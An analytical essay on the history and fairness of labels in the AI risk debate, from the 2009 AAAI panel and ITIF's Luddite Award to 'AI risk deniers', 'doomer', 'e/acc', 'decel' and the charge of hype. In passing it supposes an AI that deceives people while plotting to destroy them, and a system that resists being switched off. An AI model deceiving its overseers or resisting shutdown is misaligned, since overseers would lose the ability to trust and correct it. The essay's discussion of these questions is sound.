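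The panel's instructions were already slanted toward skepticism. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the future, which implies that some of the worries are myths but only that others may be real.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Its members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. "Radical" covered the views of people who expected a technological utopia as well as those of pessimists. But the phrase "futurists and science-fiction authors" attributes these ideas to writers with little scientific standing, although the British mathematician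 I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965.

The panel also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. People who ask for research that might prove them wrong are sceptics in the ordinary sense. The report is weakest where it advises telling the public about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes and sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It gives no probability, and almost its only reason is that progress in AI had been somewhat disappointing.

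In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the researchers had found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years after the panel, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear reliably. So the judgement that outsiders were alarmist had depended partly on an estimate of how fast AI would improve, which many of the researchers later abandoned. That doesn't show that the outsiders were right about the danger, because faster progress supports claims about capability more directly than claims about risk.

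### "Alarmists" and the Luddite Award

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, published a survey of AI risk scepticism in 2021. Its bibliography contains several names for people who worry about AI. In 2001 John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to "Bill Joy and the doom-and-gloom technofuturists". A 2007 paper was titled "Countering the Frankenstein Complex". In 2016 the writer Cory Doctorow published a post whose title presupposes that the beliefs are dumb, "AI Alarmism: why smart people believe dumb things about our future AI overlords".

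Both sides used titles that suggested a fault in their opponents' thinking. In 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", and a reply appeared under the title "Superintelligence: The Idea That Smart People Refuse to Think About". A commenter on an online forum objected to Cegłowski's use of "alarmists" ("what nice, neutral phrasing") and pointed out that the opinion he stated at the end of the talk was rather agnostic. If the commenter is right, the label implied more confidence than Cegłowski had.

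The best-known label was "Luddite". In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, announced ten nominees for its annual "Luddite Award". ITIF (2015) listed "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" first, and gave Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as examples. The second entry also named Hawking, for supporting a ban on "killer robots". The other nominees had little to do with AI risk. For example, Ohio was nominated for banning red light cameras.

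A month later, ITIF (2016) declared the alarmists the winners of a public vote. They received 27 percent, well above an even share of 10 percent, but nearly three-quarters of voters chose another candidate.

Later accounts made the award more personal than it was. According to Fortune (2023), Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated, but ITIF's two announcements don't mention Gates and give the award to a "loose coalition" rather than to named individuals. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said of Hawking and Musk, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He added that Musk invested more than almost anyone in advancing AI research, but he also said that the two men had given "aid and comfort" to a "neo-Luddite impulse". People who saw only the award's name would not have learned that he didn't consider either man a Luddite.

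The label "Luddite" also rests on doubtful history. Atkinson said that Ned Ludd wanted to "halt industrial progress". Fortune describes the original Luddites as skilled users of the textile technology of their time who objected to how wealthy industrialists were destroying their livelihoods. On that account, the label fits Musk poorly, because he is a wealthy industrialist himself.

ITIF argued that frightening people about AI distracts them from its benefits and could reduce investment in research. This argument works only if the danger is small, because slower investment could be a good result if AI might really kill everyone. The announcements do little to show that the danger is small beyond calling the scenarios "sci-fi". Atkinson wrote about the question at greater length in 2016, under the title "'It's Going to Kill Us!' And Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence".

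### The first "AI risk deniers"

The counter-label "AI risk deniers" appeared about a month before ITIF announced its nominees, in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by their cause and by whether they arise before or after deployment. He argued that the most important problem was people deliberately building malevolent AI. He mentioned the deniers only in passing, as "comprised of critics of AI Safety research". In his 2021 survey he traces the term to this paper, though someone else may have used it earlier.

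Under this definition, anyone who criticises the research field is a denier, even a person who thinks AI is very dangerous but finds the field's work useless. The definition doesn't include anything about evidence, consensus or tactics. The argument that Yampolskiy attributes to the deniers, that the supposed dangers depend on how engineers build future systems and may never appear, isn't evasive. He doesn't refute it, but answers correctly that it doesn't apply to systems that somebody designs to do harm. Most of his critics could accept this without changing their minds about accidental catastrophe.

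The paper's acknowledgements list Musk and the Future of Life Institute as partial funders. Musk was therefore helping to pay for research that called critics "deniers" shortly before ITIF called him an alarmist. It would be unfair to conclude that the money influenced Yampolskiy's choice of words, just as it would be to assume that any sceptic employed by a technology company is protecting it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a related noun in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, writing that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers, some of whom even denied that AI could achieve its long-term goals. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. Russell was describing people who deny that AI can reach a certain level of capability, whereas Yampolskiy's deniers reject the claim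 that it is a risk. Russell's bus comparison fits a researcher who is trying to build human-level AI and says it is impossible. It is less fair to the many researchers who were building systems for narrow tasks and were not aiming for human-level AI.

By then, either side of the debate could be accused of denialism. Yampolskiy's survey lists objections for later study, including the claim that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans, misleads the public about science and so contributes to "general science denialism".

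### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked whether companies might use doubt about superintelligence as tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people express publicly for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and he acknowledged that the same statement can have both motives.

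Baum gave several reasons to expect the tactic to work even better for AI than it had for tobacco:

- Many of the relevant experts build the technology, so they and their employers would suffer from restrictions. It is as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had studied whether it causes cancer.
- Scepticism was already common among AI researchers, who remembered the "AI winters", periods when grand promises had failed and funders had withdrawn. A company would not need to pay for doubt that already existed.
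- Nobody can easily resolve the uncertainty, because the technology doesn't exist yet and testing it might itself be dangerous. Climate forecasts at least start from simple physics.
- Some of the companies, such as Facebook and Google, also influence what the public reads.

These are reasons to think that politicised scepticism could succeed, but not evidence that anyone had tried it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter* accurately summarises the paper as finding "small hints" in current debates. Baum found no advertising campaigns and few attacks on scholars. The main exception was an article in which Etzioni quoted a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom with Donald Trump, for which Etzioni apologised. Baum's other hints were that some researchers seemed to be defending their field's reputation, that the psychologist Steven Pinker had made arguments Baum thought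 poorly informed, and that Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Eric Schmidt had made sceptical remarks. He admitted that Pinker's motives were undocumented and that attributing Zuckerberg's remarks to commercial motives might be conjecture. He also cited contrary evidence from a survey of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities, only two of which dismissed concerns about its risks.

Baum had no evidence about AI comparable to the tobacco companies' internal documents. Without such evidence, his distinction is hard to apply, because a sincere sceptic and a paid one can publish the same sentence. He also saw that companies could instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their care for the environment. So we can't predict which opinion a company will express from its interest in avoiding regulation.

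In a companion paper on misinformation, Baum considered how to keep false claims about superintelligence from spreading. Yampolskiy's survey repeats Baum's suggestions, including to "create reputation costs". That might be reasonable for someone who keeps repeating a claim that researchers have refuted. But Baum wrote that there was no scientific consensus on superintelligence, so threatening people's reputations could silence some who are right.

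### What the 2021 survey conceded

In his survey, Yampolskiy borrows the definition of denial from the climate debate, but he accepts the word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence about superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing AI systems.

This is a large concession, because most of the people in the survey doubt forecasts about machines that nobody has built. By Yampolskiy's own standard they are sceptics, and the comparison with climate denial doesn't apply to them. "Denialist" could fairly describe someone who insisted that existing systems had never caused accidents or made biased decisions, since both are documented.

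He doesn't keep to the distinction. The survey proposes education to reduce "AI risk denialism" and says it is difficult for a "sharp mind" to read the best literature and remain unconvinced. A well-read critic can hardly count as evidence against that claim, because anyone who remains unconvinced can be dismissed as poorly read or dull. The survey also says that some of the arguments in Cegłowski's talk are too weak to describe and that their names, such as the argument from "Emus", hint at their quality, but a silly name is no evidence that an argument is bad.

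The survey's example of the 2009 panel is also a poor fit. The panel did not contradict a scientific consensus, since its members were leading AI researchers and most of their field seems to have agreed with them. Yampolskiy suggests removing the bias from the panel's advice, partly by replacing scientists' "comfort" with their "position". That is a good edit, and his own term "denialism" would have benefited from a similar change.

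The category of sceptics is broader than its name suggests. Some of the objections in the survey come from people who may think AI is extremely dangerous:

| Objection | What it rejects | Must the objector think AI is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible | A capability claim | No, weaker systems could still do great harm |
| We can always switch it off | A risk claim | Largely, at least as regards losing control |
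| Climate change and pandemics matter more | The priority of AI safety | No |
| Nobody can make AI safe, so safety research is a waste | The value of the research | No, the objector may be more worried than the researchers |
| Smarter beings ought to replace us | The view that this would be bad | No, the objector may expect it to happen |

A follow-up two years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), distinguishes denialism from scepticism more clearly. It defines denialism as dismissing the idea that the dangers exist, and scepticism as accepting that there is some risk but doubting its extent. But it also describes denialists as people who think the benefits of AI far outweigh its risks. Someone can think that and still accept that the risks exist, as a surgeon can about an operation.

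In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort all the objections, including the merely sceptical ones, by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they treat every sceptic as mistaken before examining any arguments. They promise in the introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say, more sensibly, that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

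### Whose consensus counts

Calling someone a denialist only makes sense if there is a consensus for them to reject. In his survey, Yampolskiy appeals to the consensus of the AI safety community, but people mostly join that community because they already think AI is dangerous. Virologists, by contrast, did not enter their field because they already believed that HIV causes AIDS.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think the risk is serious. Half of these 100 move into safety research, and so do 1 percent of the other 900. The new field then has 50 + 9 = 59 members, of whom about 85 percent think the risk is serious, compared with 10 percent of the original researchers. The 85 percent figure would be the same whether the arguments that persuaded the 100 were good or bad. Agreement inside the field is therefore very weak evidence for or against its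 view.

The best reply is that the wider group of AI researchers is no better placed to judge. Knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how it might fail, and an engineer who hasn't studied the arguments about loss of control has no special authority on them. Yampolskiy adds that people can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory. Baum's point about the agronomists supports Yampolskiy, since AI researchers have careers and funding to protect. Self-selection probably affects them too, because people who expect AI to end the world have a good reason not to build it.

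This reply refutes the sceptics' argument that AI must be safe because most AI researchers aren't worried, but it doesn't justify the charge of denial. If neither the builders' opinion nor the safety researchers' opinion can settle the question, there is no expert consensus to deny. Specialists in tobacco and cancer could show outsiders their patients' death rates, but researchers studying the safety of superintelligence had no comparable record in 2021 because there was no superintelligence to observe.

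Yampolskiy also weakens his own appeal to consensus. To the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents their views and that facts don't depend on a vote. If every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5, he writes, it would still be wrong. He is right, but the same applies to a vote among safety researchers. He could rely on the evidence alone, which he calls "overwhelming" in his conclusion, but he has already conceded that it is weaker for superintelligence, the subject of most of the dispute.

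His most useful suggestion is to have impartial juries of scientists from other fields weigh the evidence for a particular claim. Outsiders would have less to gain from either answer, but they would need time to learn the subject and would still depend on the two camps to explain it. The organisers would have to choose a claim precise enough to judge, such as whether a certain kind of system would resist being switched off.

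## The spread of "doomer", 2022 to 2024

Until about 2021, critics mostly called people who feared AI "alarmists". By the end of 2023, the usual word was "doomer". People worried about oil had been calling each other, and sometimes themselves, "doomers" since the mid-2000s.

### Oil, memes and the climate

"Doomer" once meant a judge, and Merriam-Webster lists "one that pronounces sentence" as an archaic meaning. The modern word comes from the "peak oil" movement, which expected world oil production to reach a maximum soon and then decline. Wiktionary's first definition is still someone who believes that running out of oil will inevitably bring a severe recession and then mass starvation.

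In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a blogger signing as "Doctor Doom" described how he joined and left the movement. A website had persuaded him that it was too late to switch to other fuels and that billions would die. He became only a "sort-of" doomer, because he would not surrender to fate. He soon met fatalists, who thought preparing was pointless, and "powerdowners", who had a plan for winding industrial society down to small-scale farming and seemed to look forward to it. He found them hard to tell apart because both groups thought the end of modern life was inevitable.

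When he changed his mind, the doomers called him an "optimist", which by his account meant anyone who did not think that collapse was inevitable. He preferred "realist". Hemenway (2010) reports in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in the movement "chafe at the label of doomer". But after Hemenway predicted only unemployment and hardship, hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naive optimist and a "cornucopian". Nearly everyone whom critics now call an AI doomer would be an optimist by the peak-oil definition, because they think people can still prevent the catastrophe.

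In September 2018, users of the anonymous forum 4chan added a "doomer" to a family of cartoon characters whose names rhyme with "boomer". He was a man in his twenties who had given up on friends, work and the future. A "doomer girl" followed in January 2020, and women on other sites soon adopted her.

Meanwhile the word had entered the climate debate. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe, and the arguments over his essay introduced "doomer" to a wider public. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked a similar paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, as a "dangerous new strain of crypto-denialism", because he thought despair would lead to the same inaction as denial. Mann thought climate change was very dangerous, but he objected to Bendell giving up. In the AI debate, the word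 is usually applied to people who are demanding action, often by critics who see little need for it.

### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement

Two posts by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year working on safety at OpenAI, show the vocabulary changing. In *Reform AI Alignment*, from November 2022, he divided "AI-riskers" into an Orthodox and a Reform branch. The Orthodox branch followed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks extinction is very likely, and worried almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while plotting to destroy them. The Reform branch worried at least as much about bad people using powerful AI. Aaronson counted himself as Reform, so he was applying "AI-risker" to himself as well as to those he disagreed with.

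OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days later. By March 2023, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson used the terms "AI doomerism" and "Orthodox AI-doomers", and the new noun no longer included him. He gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought research should continue "with extreme caution". Another computer scientist used "AI doomers" in the comments without explaining it, so the word must already have been familiar to some readers, though one writer's posts aren't enough to date the change precisely.

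"Doomer" also had an obvious source in the jargon of the people it described, who had used the expression P(doom) since about 2009. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post from January 2024, complained that the expression had become a way to signal membership in their subculture, and that opponents responded to it with pithy insults like "doomer".

ChatGPT made AI risk a subject for newspapers, and hostile articles followed. In the spring of 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* said that "AI Doomerism is becoming mainstream" and blamed the mass media. The word "playbook" presupposes that the doomers' warnings are a tactic.

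Two public statements in spring 2023 gave critics a large group to call "doomers". In March, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. The label fits them poorly, because people who thought extinction was certain would not ask governments to reduce the risk.

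The word "doomer" reached general audiences in November 2023, when OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* called the reasons "unclear", but described a conflict between "doomers" and "boomers". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, the magazine used "doomers" to mean people who believe AI could threaten humanity's existence if its development goes unchecked. Two days later an NPR presenter asked a guest, in a transcript from the radio station WSHU (2023), "who is a boomer, and who is a doomer?" The guest answered that boomers expect AI to improve the world, for instance through better medicine.

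Aaronson could fit both definitions, because he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. A University of Edinburgh commentary noted that the lack of clear reasons for the dismissal had fuelled speculation about ideology, then described the two ideological camps, so the labels took the place of the missing explanation. They also outlasted the crisis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

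### "Accelerationist" and "decel"

The people at the other end of the debate mostly chose their own name. Accelerationism originally meant the view, associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, that speeding up capitalism and technology would transform society radically. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* describes left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" accelerationist camps on Twitter. It traces effective accelerationism to a few pseudonymous users who announced it on 31 May 2022, one of whom boasted of having invented a new philosophy.

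The next day another founder, who called himself Beff Jezos, wrote in a tweet reproduced by Know Your Meme that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to control AI. The founders thus had labels for their opponents almost from the start. "Effective" is also what Bentham called a eulogistic word, because it implies approval of what it describes. The name plays on "effective altruism", a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that supplied many of the people worried about AI.

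The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the political scientist Samo Burja's reply that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword". But investors such as Marc Andreessen added "e/acc" to their profiles, which suggests they didn't consider it an insult.

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", came from this movement as a label for others. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines it fairly neutrally, as someone who thinks that technologies such as AI are developing dangerously fast and that people should deliberately slow them down. In its example sentence, taken from a technology news site, decels still favour building AI and "just want to be more careful about it." But *Don't be a decel*, an October 2023 essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, calls the word "derogatory". Studio Dirt's list of 2023 labels includes the related "safetycel", which sounds like "incel",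 a word for men bitter about their lack of sexual success.

Noahpinion concedes that most decels would not describe themselves that way, but argues that their beliefs slow progress. Judging people by the effects of what they advocate is reasonable, but the essay groups too much together. It treats opposition to vaccines, solar power and AI as parts of one trend, although the arguments have little in common and someone who signed the pause letter may support both vaccines and solar power. One reader replied that the warnings about extinction came from computer scientists and engineers, citing the extinction statement. He said he agreed with the blogger about most technologies but thought AI was different.

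"Accelerationist" can be unfair in the same way. Cambridge Dictionary defines e/acc as the belief that technologies should develop as fast as possible "without any restrictions". Someone can oppose a six-month pause, or think a particular law is badly drafted, without believing this.

### Plausible, probable or hopeless

*What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page on AISafety.info, which answers common questions about AI risk, distinguishes three positions that can get a person called a doomer. Many AI researchers and heads of laboratories think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices to prevent it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think it is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. Fatalists think it is inevitable and that trying to prevent it is a waste of effort. This view is rare in the AI debate, though fairly common in others.

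Yet the dictionary meaning is close to fatalism. A newer Merriam-Webster entry describes doomers as extreme pessimists who often believe that nothing can be done.

Two probabilities make the difference easier to see. Let p be the chance of extinction if people carry on as they are, and q the chance if they adopt a precaution such as compulsory safety tests.

| Position | What it claims | What would refute it |
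|---|---|---|
| Extinction is plausible enough to act on | p is not negligible, and q is far enough below p to justify the cost | The danger is negligible, or no precaution is worth its cost |
| Extinction is probable | p is well above 50 percent | People will more likely than not avoid it |
| Nothing can be done | p and q are both close to 100 percent | A single precaution that would work |

Suppose Jones thinks p is 10 percent and that compulsory tests would bring it down to 8. She has to defend the 10 percent and show that a reduction of two percentage points is worth the cost of the tests. If her critics treat her as a fatalist, they can say that prophecies of certain doom have always failed, that she ought to stop campaigning if she believes hers, or that sensible precautions would help. These are good answers to a fatalist, but Jones never prophesied certain doom, and she agrees about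 the precautions. Her position contradicts fatalism, because she needs q to be lower than p and the fatalist says it is not. She will still have to spend much of the debate explaining that she doesn't think everyone is certain to die.

The ambiguity can also help the other side. A writer who thinks extinction is nearly certain can point to the eminent people who signed the extinction statement, although signing it commits them only to the view that the danger is serious. Critics can then fairly ask which claim the signatories support.

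Even people close to the subject disagree about how high a P(doom) makes someone a doomer. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* reserves the word for those with very high estimates, often above 95 percent. These people think that stopping all advanced AI research of the relevant kind could prevent the disaster, so they are not fatalists. AISafety.info reports a proposal by Rob Bensinger to replace the word with four bands: "risk fractionalists" below 2 percent, "wary" from 2 to 20, "alarmed" from 20 to 80 and "grim" above 80. The bands are more informative, though "grim" describes a mood more than an estimate. AISafety.info also records occasional uses of "doomer" for people who expect AI to put artists out of work, and even for people who think AI is "doomed" to remain incapable and so reject the capability claims that most AI doomers start from.

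### The dispute on LessWrong

In 2023 a member of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, asked other members to stop saying "doomer". The main objection was that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have seen, I think this is likely" can revise that view next month, but being a doomer sounds like a lasting trait. The experiments with "carrot-eater" and similar nouns give this some support. The post also quoted the essayist Paul Graham, who holds that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity.

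The post's author worried, second, that the label would encourage tribalism. People tend to share the opinions of those around them, so a name for a cluster of opinions easily becomes a name for a group of friends, who then start defending the group. Outsiders had also imposed the word, often in mockery, and it sounded like "boomer" in the dismissive phrase "OK boomer". Finally, the word was ambiguous: the author had taken it to mean a P(doom) above about 80 percent, but people at a party gave different answers when asked.

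Groups sometimes take over an insult and make it harmless. The author thought "rats", for the rationalists who gather on LessWrong, might be an example, but doubted that reclaiming "doomer" would help, since a reclaimed name is still an identity. The post suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" for people who needed a short term, and otherwise a plain description such as "people who assign 80+% to doom". The plain description is better. "AI pessimist" is less rude than "doomer", but it still names a type of person, so the objection about identity applies to it too.

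Several readers disagreed. One blamed the hostility on the design of social media and expected changing the vocabulary to make almost no difference. Another doubted that anyone on the forum used the word. A third replied that people at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, often used it, without contempt, to describe a real cluster of views. The author agreed that some people with a high P(doom) called themselves doomers, as shorthand or to reclaim the word, usually after others had used it as an insult.

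One commenter who used the word this way objected that "AI pessimist" describes only one of the beliefs in the cluster. Another pointed out that it also fits people outside the cluster, such as the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of talk about extinction. Both objections to "AI pessimist" are sound, but even if the cluster is real, it may be much smaller than the set of people the public calls doomers. A researcher in Berkeley may use "doomer" to mean Yudkowsky's circle, while a newspaper reader takes it to mean everyone who signed the extinction statement.

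The bluntest reply came from a commenter who argued that people will inevitably find a name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and that its members had failed to supply a usable one. They used to call themselves the "AI safety" community. Yudkowsky then decided that too many people with other concerns had adopted the phrase, and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but hardly anyone used it. The commenter felt forced to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and chose the rude one. This explains why "doomer" survives in casual talk, where a short word is convenient. It is a weaker excuse in an article or a law, which has room to say "people who think AI may cause human extinction".

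One reader also predicted that critics would answer, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers." Another reader didn't remember anybody using that term, although Yampolskiy had used it in print in 2015.

In another discussion, members looked for a name as short and as respectful as "doomers" for people who expect AI to turn out well. Suggestions included "foomers", "Sunnysiders", "AI maniacs" and "deniers". A supporter of "deniers" thought a neutral observer would not find it harsher than "doomers", and argued that rejecting the extinction statement was irrational, or at least uninformed. An opponent accepted the statement but rejected the name because AI researchers have much less evidence than climate scientists, guessing that they have perhaps a hundred data points compared with trillions. The opponent was right that thin evidence makes disagreement more reasonable. The supporter could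 still answer that "AI poses some risk of extinction" is a weaker claim than "AI will kill everyone" and needs much less evidence.

### More than two camps

People would still sort everyone into two groups even if the groups had better names. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) criticise this habit in *Views on AI aren't binary*, first posted in December 2023. They discuss a dispute related to the one between doomers and accelerationists, in which the two camps are "Ethics", whose members supposedly care about present harms such as discrimination, and "Alignment", whose members supposedly care about extinction. They describe both stereotypes in detail, but tell readers who are short of time to skip to the debunking.

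Some of the pause letter's sharpest critics were researchers who thought it distracted attention from harms that AI companies were already causing. They opposed the letter without wanting faster or less regulated AI, so neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" described them.

Bristow and colleagues find loaded words on both sides of their own dispute. Calling concerns "near term" can suggest that the people who hold them are short-sighted, while people who call their own concerns "long term" credit themselves with foresight. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies.

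Bristow and colleagues' main evidence for a wider spread of opinion is a list of nine questions that divide people who work on AI, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models will be a significant danger, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction. If the yes-or-no answers were independent, there would be 512 possible combinations, and two camps would cover only two of them. Two camps would be enough if the answers correlated perfectly, and Bristow and colleagues accept that the answers may correlate with the divide. They cite people who fit neither stereotype, without counting them, and mention groups that cut across the divide, including e/acc and supporters of open-source software. They also find that the political left and right both include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

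This shows that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. The paper's diagrams of opinion are sketches by individuals, several of them from social media posts, and Bristow and colleagues know of no comprehensive map. They also withhold some references to protect the people involved, which makes parts of the paper hard to check. They say that disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control drives many of the other disagreements. If so, a person's answer to that one question may predict much of what they think, but the answer is a probability, so people need not fall into two groups.

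They worry that sorting people into opposed groups escalates conflicts, and cite political scientists who have found this in other disputes. Their remedies include testing contested claims and praising "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on some point.

The best argument for dividing the debate into two camps is that decisions often have only two outcomes. A person either signed the pause letter or did not, and OpenAI's directors had to keep Altman or dismiss him. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) puts an "accel/decel" split "at the heart of the OpenAI power struggle", although it says that non-disclosure agreements hid the full truth. Legislators with many different opinions on a bill must still vote yes or no, and campaigners need to know who is on which side.

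The two sides of a vote on a pause may not match the "doomer" and "accelerationist" camps. Someone with a P(doom) of 60 percent might oppose a pause because she expects only the careful laboratories to obey it, while someone with a P(doom) of 5 percent might support it because he thinks a six-month delay would do little harm. Calling supporters "doomers" and opponents "accelerationists" would mislabel both people. It would also hide their disagreement about whether laboratories would comply, which they could investigate together. "Supporters of the pause" and "opponents of the pause" describe the two sides accurately, and the labels stop applying when the proposal changes.

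## "Hype" as a charge against both sides, from 2021

Critics level the charge of hype both at people who promise that AI will cure cancer and at people who warn that it will kill everyone. In the critics' view, the warnings exaggerate what a product can do just as the promises do, because a machine that could end the world would have to be astonishingly capable, and fear of it therefore works as advertising. Calling the people who give these warnings "doomers", a word that came from the peak-oil movement, mocks them for their gloom, while accusing them of hype implies that they are helping to sell something.

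A company accused of hyping AI's benefits can answer by delivering them. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most people now find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". In the same passage, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), Amodei accepts that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises. People who warn of extinction cannot answer the charge this way, because only the catastrophe would fully prove them right, so the argument about them tends to turn to their motives.

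### From "criti-hype" to *The AI Con*

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a blog post, "You're Doing It Wrong". He was complaining about critics of technology who believe a company's inflated claims but present the promised benefits as dangers. A scholar who warns that an app controls its users' minds, for example, has accepted the company's boast to its advertisers. In 2024, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel criticised progressive academics for studying the latest "emerging" technologies, which few people use yet, instead of the ones that are already doing harm.

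Vinsel was accusing these critics of credulity, and people can be credulous without having anything to sell. Vice's podcast *Cyber*, which interviewed him, instead suggested a sales motive, saying that new technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". Anyone can test the charge of credulity by comparing a claim with the technology, but the charge of salesmanship also requires evidence about the speaker.

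The charge that such warnings are salesmanship spread in 2023, when AI executives signed the statement on extinction. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* had already made the charge in its title. Three days after the statement came out, *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023) called the industry signatories "the merchants of artificial intelligence" and pointed out that they had just spent several weeks asking politicians for limited regulation. An opinion piece in Undark, republished by The Wire Science, asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". It suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat costs companies less than dealing with present harms, and that doomsaying is good marketing. In August, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna,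 dismissed the warnings as "glorified press releases".

Andrew Ng proposed another motive. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes him as saying that some large companies spread fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In the same article, the investor Garry Tan more cautiously suggests that "doomers" may be helping large firms unintentionally, because small firms can't afford to comply with heavy regulation. Tan's claim is about effects, so it could be true even if everyone involved is sincere.

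These theories are hard to reconcile. Talk of extinction may impress investors, but politicians who believe it may also restrict the company. Telling regulators that the product could kill everyone is a risky way to distract them from present harms.

Bender and Hanna made the charge at book length in *The AI Con* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "How to Fight Big Tech's Hype". A con is a deliberate deception, so the title makes a claim about motives as well as technology. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, has since called the companies' warnings "doom trolling". In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that almost every version of the companies' pitch now sounds suspicious.

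### When a motive matters

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, says of the extinction warnings: "This is nonsense with no basis in fact, so why do people say it?" The question assumes the warnings are false, so no answer to it can help to show that they are. As evidence, the commentary also lists earlier panics, such as a 1964 prediction of famine, but a list of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail.

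A speaker's stake in a claim matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is serious, and then hears a warning. How much she should change her estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give the warning if the danger is serious than if it is slight. The figures below are invented, and the last column is calculated with Bayes' rule.

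| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is slight | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with nothing to gain | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Executive who gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Executive who would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 10% |

For the executive who gains from alarm, the calculation is (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 0.13. His interest makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence. In the last row it is completely worthless, yet the estimate stays at 10 percent. To lower it, the listener would need a reason to think that executives warn more often when the danger is slight.

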